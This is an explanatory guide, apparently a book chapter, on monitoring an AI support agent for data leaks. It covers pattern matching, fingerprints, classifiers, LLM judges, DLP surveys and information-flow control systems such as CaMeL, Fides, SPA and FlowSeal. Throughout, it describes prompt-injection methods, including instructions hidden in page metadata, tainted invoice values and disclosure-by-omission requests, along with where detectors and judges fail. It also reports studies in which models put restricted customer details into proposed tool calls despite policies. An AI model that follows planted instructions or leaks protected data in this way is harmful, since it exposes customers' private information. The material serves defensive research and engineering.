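3. Add up the results and the digits left alone. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Payment companies publish the number 4012 8888 8888 1881 for testing. The lower row shows each digit after the first two steps.

| Number | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
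|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The lower row adds up to 90, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 91 and the number would fail. The test catches any error in a single digit and almost every swap of two neighbouring digits, because its inventor designed it to catch typing mistakes.

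One random number in ten also passes the check-digit test. If a day's emails contained 5,000 parcel numbers of 16 digits, about 500 would look like valid card numbers. The monitor can reduce these false matches by also requiring the opening digits that card issuers use. It still can't determine whose card it has found, and it misses card numbers that the agent writes out as words. The test also can't detect most of the customer database, including names, street addresses and delivery dates, because that data has no check digit.

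### Comparing text with the company's own data

Exact matching searches for the actual values in the company's records. The company puts each protected value into a standard form, for example without spaces or capital letters. It then applies a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same fixed-length code and can't feasibly be reversed. The monitor converts the words and numbers in an outgoing email in the same way and checks the resulting codes against the stored ones, so it doesn't need a readable copy of the customer database. Short values such as phone numbers require a secret key in the calculation. Otherwise, a thief who stole the codes could hash every possible phone number and look for matches.

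Each code can identify the customer it belongs to. Exact matching can therefore detect when an email to customer A contains customer B's address, which the patterns in Aegis cannot do.

False alarms come mainly from common values. A customer's surname, May, would match many emails about deliveries in that month, so a sensible rule requires a match on two fields from the same record. The monitor misses data whose form has changed in a way the standardising step doesn't undo, because altering one character changes the whole code. It also misses data about customers who signed up after the company last updated the codes.

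Document fingerprints extend the idea to running text, such as the staff-only wiki pages. The company splits each confidential page into overlapping sequences of words and stores a hash of each sequence. Suppose a page contains the sentence "Refunds above 200 euros need approval from the duty manager". It has six five-word sequences, starting with "refunds above 200 euros need" and "above 200 euros need approval". An email that includes only the last six words of the sentence still shares two of these sequences, so the monitor can detect the copied fragment.

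Replacing "euros" with "pounds" changes four of the six five-word sequences, and a paraphrase that keeps no five words in a row leaves nothing to match. Shorter sequences survive more editing but also match more everyday phrases. Standard greetings and passages that also appear on public help pages cause false alarms too, unless the company removes their sequences from its list.

A planted marker is a false record that no legitimate task needs, such as an invented customer with a unique email address. If the address appears in an outgoing message, something has almost certainly gone wrong. False alarms are rare and usually come from backups, exports and staff running tests. However, markers can't reveal a leak that doesn't include one. If 1,000 of a million customer records are markers, a leak of one random record has a 0.1% chance of including a marker, while a leak of 1,000 random records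 has a 63% chance. Markers can therefore expose bulk theft, but they would almost never catch the support agent sending B's record to A.

All four methods compare text with text, which takes well under a millisecond for a typical email. A long list of patterns doesn't have to slow the search much, since some algorithms can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass. Upkeep takes more effort, because somebody has to refresh the hashes and fingerprints whenever the data changes.

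### Classifiers and judges

A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score texts, for instance by how likely they are to contain a planted instruction. The monitor acts when a score exceeds a threshold the company chooses. Unlike a fingerprint, a classifier can recognise wording that was not in its training examples, but it tends to fail on text that looks unlike them. Many classifiers are small by the standards of language models, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and on suitable hardware they typically add a delay of milliseconds to tens of milliseconds.

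A language model acting as a judge receives the content and a question about it, such as whether an email discloses more than the customer asked for. Unlike the text-matching methods, it can take the task and the company's written rules into account. Each check requires another model call, which often adds a large fraction of a second or more. The judge also reads the same text as the agent, so an attacker can plant instructions aimed at the judge too.

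The wording of a judge's prompt greatly affects what it flags. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of a prompt on about 10,000 texts, some harmless and some with planted instructions. The judge caught between 11% and 93% of the planted instructions, depending on the version. The version that caught 93% asked the model to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts and 91.1% of one set of harmless emails. A company that tests one prompt on one set of texts therefore learns little about how the judge will behave on its own mail.

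### How common planted instructions are on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for well-known phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. Google's Gemini model then assessed each passage's intent and whether the passage fitted the surrounding page, and people reviewed the output. The extra stages were necessary because most of the matches were in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

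The real instructions were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and Google thought these were unsophisticated. But it found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. Without the underlying counts, a company can't work out from that percentage how often its agent would meet such a page. Forcepoint, a data security company, released its own evidence of web attacks in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

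For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Giancarlo Pellegrino searched about half of the October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They rejected classifiers as too expensive at that scale. The search produced 27,860 matches. Checking confirmed 12,075 of them, and the other 57% were false. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search would have missed unusual wordings, so the true number is probably higher.

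Across this archive and two smaller sources, about 70% of the planted instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. A monitor therefore has to check everything the agent will receive, including the hidden text. The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions, in 5,200 trials. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the instructions in up to 8% of cases, with smaller models complying most often. The rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

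These figures describe web pages aimed at any AI system that visits them. They don't apply to the support agent's tickets, because an attacker can use tickets to write directly to one company's agent as often as they like.

### Checking what the agent reads

Many companies screen tool results with a small classifier and drop anything it flags. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested this approach with fifteen detectors and two language-model judges, using two public test suites for agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu first ran those calls with no attacker and no model, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and counted any result that changed as injected.

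Liu also used BIPIA, an older test set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table gives seven of the seventeen results. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. For the other columns, Liu adjusted the threshold until 1% of the harmless texts in that set caused an alarm.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
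|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | not reported | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

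A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, its false alarms would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. For example, it gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts and on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though those attacks appeared in training as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing attacks it had never seen, so familiarity with an attack's wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent suites. Liu found no overlap between the suites and the public data used to train it, but its training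 examples did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which is how an agent receives them.

Liu found that the detectors' rankings on the two agent suites were more alike for false alarms than for attacks caught. On a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, the rankings scored 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for attacks caught. A company can therefore learn a good deal by running a detector on its own agent's harmless tool results, which requires no attacks. Simple changes may then reduce false alarms. When Liu told Sheltron that a text came from a tool, its false alarms on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

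If false alarms were independent, even a 1% rate per call would interrupt about 18% of harmless sessions for an agent that makes 20 calls in each. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on what a detector would achieve against an attacker who adapts to it. The support agent can use such a detector to reduce hijackings, but its outgoing messages need checks that work even after a hijacking succeeds.

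The other incoming check removes data that the task doesn't need. If a customer asks about a late parcel, the agent needs the delivery date but not the payment history, so the monitor can drop that field from the database's reply, as Redpanda's system does. Free text is harder to filter. A customer may paste their card number into a ticket, and the monitor can use the Luhn test to find and mask it before the ticket enters the context. However, one in ten 16-digit parcel numbers would also pass the test, and the agent can't trace a parcel if the monitor has masked its number.

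### Checking what the agent sends

The monitor can check an email's recipients without interpreting the text. It compares every address, including those in the CC and BCC fields, with the address on file for the ticket's author. A customer who writes from a new address will cause a false alarm, which the company can resolve by confirming the customer's identity.

To check the contents, the monitor can search the message for exact matches to protected values and require that each one belong to the recipient. This rule would stop B's address from going to A, even if the agent had chosen the wrong record by mistake. It would also stop some legitimate emails, for instance where two members of a household have separate accounts with the same phone number.

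Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that permission to read a field doesn't imply permission to send it. An agent might need a customer's occupation to route that customer's request but not be allowed to pass it to a marketing service. The researchers tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, giving each invented customer profiles, a policy on using the profiles, and an untrusted memo that presented protected details as required for the task.

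In 40 of the 90 sessions with an explicit restriction, the model put restricted details into a proposed tool call. It did so in 8 of 30 sessions even under the most strongly worded policy. The researchers captured the proposals on their own machine and sent nothing, so the study shows what a model may try to send when a policy exists only as text in its context. A monitor outside the model can enforce a list of permitted fields for each tool and destination before a call runs. The list works well for calls with separate fields for name, age and occupation, but an email body has no such fields, so the monitor has to use matching, fingerprints or a judge instead.

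### Rare leaks and false alarms

The support agent makes 200,000 calls a day. Suppose two of them contain a leak, and a detector catches 95% of leaks while flagging 0.5% of harmless calls. It would produce about 1.9 true alerts a day (0.95 × 2) and 1,000 false ones (0.005 × 199,998), so only about one alert in 530 would be real. Harmless calls outnumber leaks by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless calls produces far more false alerts than true ones.

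A second stage can examine only what the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, 1.7 true alerts and 20 false ones remain, so about one alert in 13 is real. But the two stages together miss about two leaks a week, compared with about one every ten days for the first detector alone.

This calculation assumes that the second stage keeps only 2% of the first stage's false alerts, which may not hold if both stages make the same mistakes. For example, two classifiers trained on similar data may both flag the same standard paragraph in the company's emails. If half of the first stage's false alerts come from texts that the second stage also always flags, 510 false alerts remain instead of 20.

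| Arrangement | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on all calls | 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| With an independent second stage | 20 | 1.7 | 8% |
| With a second stage that shares half the errors | 510 | 1.7 | 0.3% |
| One detector on emails only | 50 | 1.9 | 4% |
| Emails only, with an independent second stage | 1 | 1.7 | 63% |

The last two rows assume that the agent sends one email in each of its 10,000 daily sessions and that both leaks happen by email. Checking only those emails removes 95% of the false alerts with the same detector. A leak through a web request would then go unchecked, so the company needs its data-flow map to do this safely.

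Shared errors also matter when the company uses a second detector to find leaks that the first one misses, and acts if either raises an alert. If the detectors miss 5% and 10% of leaks independently, together they miss 0.5%. If the second misses every leak the first does, together they miss 5%, so the second adds nothing. The company can measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same examples and counting the leaks both miss. To reduce the overlap, it can give them different evidence. For example, one could examine the wording of an email while the other compares its recipient and contents with the customer database.

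The assumed false-positive rate of 0.5% may not be reliable. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) discusses a classifier, PromptSentinel-X, with the same reported rate. Its test used 465 records from the same collection as its training data, so the figure reflects at most two or three false alarms and may not hold for texts from other sources. A rate of 1% would mean 2,000 false alerts a day for the support agent.

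### Data loss prevention in practice

Companies have used these methods for years in data loss prevention (DLP) products for email, laptops and cloud storage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), published in October, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Of those whose organisations had experienced data loss, only 16% reported that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. Just over a third of incidents came to light after the data had gone, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*

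The Alliance's summary ties the 16% to each respondent's most significant incident, although IT Brew presents it as a share of all reported detections. The figure therefore doesn't measure the proportion of leaks that DLP stops. A product that blocked a hundred small leaks and missed one large one would count as a failure, and organisations that had lost no data aren't included. The survey also relies on what people remember and choose to report, and its sponsor, Jazz, sells a DLP product that it advertises with the claim that rule-based DLP is broken. Still, the survey is evidence that many companies use DLP more to investigate leaks than to prevent them. False positives are one likely reason, since the survey found that they and pressure from the business limit how strictly companies enforce their rules.

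AI tools make the task harder. Respondents chose generative AI as a route for data loss more often than any other, but only 29% could routinely report which sensitive data went to such tools over 30 days. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that older DLP was designed for people who download information and then share it, whereas an agent can connect directly to the data. He recommends adding controls close to the data.

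Several vendors now sell data loss prevention (DLP) for agents. Bedrock Data claims that its Agent DLP infers the purpose of a user's request, compares that purpose with everything the agent does in a session, and then alerts, masks data or blocks the action. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* repeats the company's promise of "minimal latency" but gives no measured delay. According to Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use*, Cyberhaven claims to trace data through an agent's prompts, tool calls and written reasoning, and to stop the data before it leaves. Neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

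Liu's results are a reason to ask for both, measured on the buyer's own data. The detectors in that study varied so widely in performance that a product's description is a poor guide to how well it works. The study covered only detectors that outsiders could download and run, including some that required a licence agreement, so it provides no evidence about closed commercial products.

### Whether the agent should have acted at all

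In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor should check whether an agent ought to have made a read, write or connection at all, rather than what the data looks like. They study AI agents on high-performance computing clusters, where many scientists share machines and storage. A hijacked agent there can hide data in the encrypted requests it normally sends to its model provider, so DLP may see only permitted traffic.

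The AEGIS system (unrelated to the Aegis that checks tool calls) gives each agent a list of the files, destinations, tools and data volumes that its task requires. Software in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. When an agent goes beyond its list, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to storage, or suspend or end its job.

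Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on four types of attack that they had implemented themselves. It detected each type in all three trials, typically after half a second. In a separate simulation, a simple DLP system they had built for comparison detected two of the four. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be up to about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. AEGIS detects a violation only after the action has begun, and in the four attacks the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time it was detected. That is very little of a scientific data set, but 50 bytes can hold a card number, and 519 can hold the names and addresses of several customers.

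Li and colleagues concede that the protection is limited by the quality of the list of permitted behaviour, and they present AEGIS as an addition to DLP. Their results suggest that both may be necessary. Without a search for known injection phrases, AEGIS detected three of the four simulated attacks but missed the one in which a compromised tool returned planted instructions.

A permitted action can also carry forbidden content. *AgentRaft* (2026), a study of agents that expose more data than their task requires, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email the total cost of an order to a tax address. The agent writes the total in the message but also attaches the full invoice. The user asked for the email and chose the recipient, so only the attachment is wrong.

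For the support agent, a rule about actions is the better way to protect customer records, because if the database tool can return only the ticket author's record, the agent never sees B's details. Such a rule can't protect the staff-only wiki pages as long as the agent is allowed to read them for background and then write to the customer.

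## Tracking data after the agent has transformed it

Suppose the support agent reads on a staff-only wiki page that refunds above 200 euros need the duty manager's approval. It then writes to a customer, "Because of the size of your order, a supervisor will have to sign this off." The email reveals the rule in different words, so a fingerprint check misses it, as it would miss a translation. The agent could also reveal the rule without mentioning it, by paying a 190-euro refund at once and holding back one of 210 euros.

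Information-flow control tracks data with labels, so it doesn't depend on wording. The system labels each piece of data when it enters, and anything the agent makes from that data inherits the label. The monitor then uses the labels to decide where the result may go. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning formalized this method mathematically for ordinary programs in 1976.

### Labels and the two rules

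A label records the data's confidentiality (C), which determines who may receive it, and its integrity (I), which is how far its origin can be trusted. Denning required labels to form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single best combination. The labels don't all have to be comparable. For example, neither customer A's data nor customer B's data is more confidential than the other, but data derived from both needs a label that respects both restrictions.

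For confidentiality, x ⊑ y means that y is at least as restrictive as x. For integrity, it means that y is at least as trusted as x. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, state the condition for data to flow from a source to a destination as follows:

C(source) ⊑ C(destination) and I(destination) ⊑ I(source)

Data may go only to a destination with at least as much protection as the data requires, and it must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. The first requirement comes from Bell and LaPadula's confidentiality model and the second from Biba's integrity model, both developed in the 1970s.

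Another pair of formulas gives the label of anything derived from two inputs, x and y:

C(result) = C(x) ⊔ C(y) and I(result) = I(x) ⊓ I(y)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that keeps both inputs' restrictions, and ⊓ for the highest level of trust that exceeds neither input's. The result is therefore as confidential as its most confidential input and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one.

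Many systems use just two confidentiality levels, public and secret. With only these levels, the support agent's monitor couldn't distinguish A's record from B's, because both would be secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that lists the people who may read the data. When data with two such labels is combined, only people on both lists may read the result.

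### A reply in five steps

Suppose customer A asks about a late parcel. The company's program, not the model, decides that every ticket gets one reply, so text in the ticket can't affect whether an email goes out. The model's context starts with instructions that the company trusts and anyone may read.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ticketing system supplies A's customer number | A and staff; trusted | A and staff; trusted |
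| 2. The agent reads the ticket | A and staff; untrusted | A and staff; untrusted |
| 3. The database returns A's record | A and staff; trusted | A and staff; untrusted |
| 4. The agent writes a reply | A and staff; untrusted | A and staff; untrusted |
| 5. The agent asks to send the reply | The recipient's address has its own label | Unchanged |

The context remains untrusted after step 3 because it still contains the ticket. The reply in step 4 gets the same label as the whole context, since the model may have used any part of it.

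The email tool has two requirements. Everyone who receives the message must be on its list of readers, and the recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The text may be untrusted, because it only informs the customer. Three versions of step 5 then have different outcomes:

- The program fills in A's address from the database, using the customer number from step 1. The address is trusted and A may read the reply, so the monitor sends it.
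- The program fills in B's address by mistake. The address is trusted, but B may not read the reply, so the monitor refuses.
- The agent takes an address from the ticket's text. The address is untrusted, so the monitor refuses, even if it really is A's new address.

The program has to fill in the address itself. If the model typed it after reading the ticket, the address would inherit the context's untrusted label, even if it matched the one on file.

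### How restrictions accumulate

If the agent also opens a wiki page labelled staff-only before it writes the reply, the context's list shrinks from "A and staff" to "staff". The monitor then blocks any email to A, even one that contains only a delivery date. The same rule would stop the agent from leaking B's record to A, however it worded the email, but the labels can't distinguish that leak from the harmless reply.

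Data is easier to track through a conventional program than through a language model. If a program calculates a delivery date from a dispatch date and a distance, a tool can analyse the code to confirm that nothing else contributed. A language model calculates each word from its whole context. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of all the data that went into it. As a session goes on, the restrictions from these labels build up until the agent can't send anything to anyone. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

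Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this build-up in groups of agents without using a language model. In the main setup, each of 1,000 tasks had 20 tool calls with random dependencies, divided among five agents. Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label that nothing could remove. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced this label or ran under it, because a policy might block any of them.

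With four sensitive calls per task, the share was about five percentage points higher when agents communicated through a central coordinator than when agents that needed each other's results were linked directly. A coordinator picks up the label of whatever it relays and can pass that label on to other agents. The share fell when more agents divided the work and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But more agents can mean many more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

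The labels spread even under the ideal arrangement, so reorganising the agents can't replace a way of lifting restrictions. Because no real agents took part, the percentages don't predict how many tasks a company would lose.

### Explicit and implicit flow

The email about the supervisor is an explicit flow, in which content moves from a source to a sink, whether copied or reworded. The two refunds are an implicit flow, in which content influences a decision but doesn't have to appear in the output. Planted text that causes an agent to choose a different tool is also an implicit flow.

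An ordinary program makes such decisions in visible branches, such as if-else statements, so a checker can add the condition's label to everything in both branches. It has to label both because a customer can also learn something when a refund doesn't arrive. A language model has no visible branches because it makes the decision in its internal calculations, and the log shows only the resulting action.

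### Fixing the plan first: CaMeL and SPA

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, gets around this by having a model write its decisions down as a program before anything untrusted arrives. Girrens and Wang describe its main steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and turns it into a program of tool calls. It never receives the results of those calls.
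2. Where the program needs to interpret untrusted text, a second, quarantined model does so. This model can't change the program.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the system checks these records against a policy for that tool.

A planted instruction can't add a step to the program, but an attacker can still supply a bad value. If an invoice contains the attacker's account number, an agent that follows a correct plan to pay the invoice will pay the attacker. The policy in step 4 can prevent this by requiring the account number to come from a trusted source. Such policies can express conditions that a simple ordering of labels can't, but the protection depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

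SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, also plans first, then checks labels through the whole plan before running any of it. Its plans use a small language with six kinds of step and no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the checker can read every dependency directly from the plan. The checker goes through the steps in order and gives each result the combined label of its inputs. At a condition, it adds the label of the tested data to both branches, so it covers implicit flows within the plan. If any tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the planning model try again, because the model could keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passed.

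Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, one of the suites Liu used to test detectors, and against 949 attacks that planted text in tool results. In half of the configurations, the planner didn't see the descriptions of the installed tools, which protects it from malicious descriptions.

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
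|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Plan first, label checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, no label checks | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, label checks | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

With the tool descriptions visible, the label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans, typically because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. When the tool descriptions were hidden, about three quarters of the runs had a plan step that SPA couldn't match to an installed tool.

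The label checks added little benefit because the planted instructions already had little chance of succeeding against a fixed plan. The test therefore provides little evidence about attackers who alter values instead. In a version of AgentDojo that splits each task over several requests, the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang consider some such loss inherent in strict integrity rules, because much legitimate work consists of acting on outside information.

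The support agent would run into two difficulties. First, SPA sets one trust requirement for a whole tool call. If the email tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects every reply that draws on the ticket's text. If the tool accepts untrusted input, SPA also accepts an address that an attacker wrote in the ticket. The five-step example avoids this by setting separate requirements for the text and the recipient, which Girrens and Wang suggest as future work.

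The second difficulty is that SPA assumes a trusted user request, and a support ticket is a request from a stranger. The company could make its own instruction, "answer this ticket", the trusted request and treat the ticket as data, but the planner would have to write the plan without reading the customer's request. The plan could have a quarantined model classify the ticket as a delivery or refund question and branch on the answer. Since that answer comes from untrusted text, every action in either branch would also be untrusted, and SPA would block the refund.

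### Hiding data from the planner: Fides

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next action after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does. To keep restrictions from accumulating, it controls which results enter the context:

1. Each tool result arrives with a confidentiality and integrity label.
2. If the result would change the context's label and so restrict later tool calls, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
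3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. Fides then fills in the stored value and keeps its label.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a quarantined model without tools reads the variable and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
5. Before a consequential tool call runs, a policy engine checks the labels. The engine follows fixed rules and doesn't ask a model for its opinion.

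For the support agent, Fides could keep the staff-only refund page in a variable. The quarantined model would check whether this order needs approval, and the planner would receive only "yes". The company's policy could allow that answer to enter the context without the page's full restrictions, because a single yes or no can reveal very little of the page.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the tools return. A planner that only passes variables around can solve these tasks but no others. Most support tickets are data-dependent, since a complaint about a broken kettle and a question about a parcel call for different actions. The planner therefore needs the fixed-format answers in step 4 to handle them, and the system's security depends on which of those answers the policy lets the planner see.

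With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every planner in the comparison, including Fides, allowed practical attacks, so hiding data alone did not stop them. With the checks on, Fides completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced completion by 6.3%. SPA's much larger losses came from a different design, model and set of policies, so the results can't be compared directly.

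Costa and colleagues also find that this kind of tracking can enforce rules about which actions the agent may take, along with a property called explicit secrecy, which covers explicit flows. It doesn't prevent every inference an observer could draw from which actions the agent took. They consider these guarantees enough to stop most practical prompt injection attacks.

### Comparing the output with its sources: FlowSeal

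An outsider may also get protected data by asking for it in a way the agent doesn't recognise as a request for disclosure. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied three classes of such requests, none of which used planted instructions. The first presents disclosure as joint work on a shared document. In the second, the agent reveals which facts are true by what it doesn't delete. The third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels, such as email and a shared page.

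Their defence, FlowSeal, works at the tool boundary:

1. The company registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people authorised to receive it.
2. When a tool returns data to the agent, FlowSeal searches the result for registered records and marks any it finds as read.
3. FlowSeal intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows the call if the recipient is trusted and blocks it if the recipient is on a list of untrusted parties.
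4. For any other recipient, a separate language model receives the records the agent has read and the exact text it proposes to send. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".
5. If the model blocks the text, the agent can ask the data's owner for consent.

The checking model in step 4 doesn't see the conversation, so the outsider's account of why the information is needed can't influence it. It can also compare the email with the protected text, whereas an ordinary judge has to guess from the email alone whether it contains something confidential. It could therefore recognise that "a supervisor will have to sign this off" comes from the refund page.

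Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with several defences that consist only of instructions in the agent's prompt, including a step-by-step consent procedure produced by an automated search. The main tests ran DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent three times on each of 105 scenarios, and another model judged the results.

| Measure | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive items leaked, joint work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
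| Sensitive items leaked, disclosure by omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Sensitive items leaked, separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |
| Authorised disclosures made | 66.6% | 32.7% |

The last row matters most for a support agent. An agent could complete the harmless tasks without disclosing sensitive information. When the owner was willing to consent and disclosure was the correct result, the agent with FlowSeal disclosed the information only about a third of the time. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. Much of a support agent's work is telling customers about their own orders, so the company would have to register each customer in advance as an authorised reader of their own record. The formal model has only one data owner, so somebody would also have to extend it to many customers.

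FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and the average time from 5.4 to 7.5 seconds, partly because the agent rewrote messages that the checker had blocked. If a support session cost the same extra amount, 10,000 sessions a day would add about $170 to daily costs.

Shim and colleagues also tried the disclosure-by-omission requests on real Gmail and Notion accounts. Another defence leaked 34.7% of the items and FlowSeal leaked none. However, this test counted only facts that appeared word for word in the shared page, so it would have missed any that were reworded, and they name rewording as the main way to get past their checker.

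They state that Fides leaves all policy enforcement to the model, which would make it vulnerable to the same requests. They didn't include Fides in their tests, so how it would have performed is unknown. Their statement also conflicts with Costa and colleagues' description of a policy engine that applies fixed rules.

### Estimating influence after a run: NeuroTaint

A company that suspects a session leaked data may want to know which source influenced which action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which is designed to work this out from the agent's log but doesn't block anything.

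NeuroTaint first builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations to find which sources could have reached each sink. It then checks each sink for evidence of an explicit flow, starting with the test that takes the least computation. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source's text, then for shared character sequences, then for similar meaning. To compare meaning, it uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. It repeats this comparison with short pieces of the source, because comparing a long web page as a whole can miss one relevant paragraph.

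If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks for an implicit flow. It replaces the source's content with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. The model also rates its confidence in that prediction. NeuroTaint treats a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the decision.

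Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, content was supposed to influence the sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios. Most of the missed flows involved repeated rewording. The false alarms came mainly from outputs that covered the same topic as a source or contained facts the model already knew.

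If the support agent's harmless sessions resembled those test cases, an 8% false-alarm rate would mean about 800 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. The real rate could be lower, since some of the cases were deliberately difficult. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the 203 flagged scenarios a second review and dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the 187 real flows. The audit itself ran after the agent had finished and added about a quarter of a second for each unit of execution.

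The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found 54.7% of flows, down from 93.5%. Much of that drop may be due to flows that never happened, because the labels were based on what each scenario was designed to cause, and stronger models sometimes stopped before reaching the sink.

Cai and colleagues report that Fides found only 54% of the flows. However, they used it as a detector that treats any path from source to sink as a flow, and it raised no alerts on four of the 20 frameworks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well Fides enforces rules during a run.

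### What each design guarantees

CaMeL, SPA and Fides enforce fixed rules, so their guarantees don't depend on a model recognising an attack. FlowSeal's guarantee doesn't cover mistakes by its checking model, and NeuroTaint offers only an estimate.

| Design | What it guarantees | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted tool output can't change the plan, and tool calls follow the policies | A trusted request; a correct and complete policy for each tool |
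| SPA | As for CaMeL, and no plan starts if one of its tool calls breaks a label rule | A trusted request; correct labels and tool policies |
| Fides | No consequential tool call runs if it violates the label policy | Trusted requests and tool descriptions; correct labels and policies |
| FlowSeal | Content derived from a protected record doesn't reach an unauthorised recipient, unless the checker errs | Every write passes through FlowSeal; the tools are honest; every sensitive record is registered |
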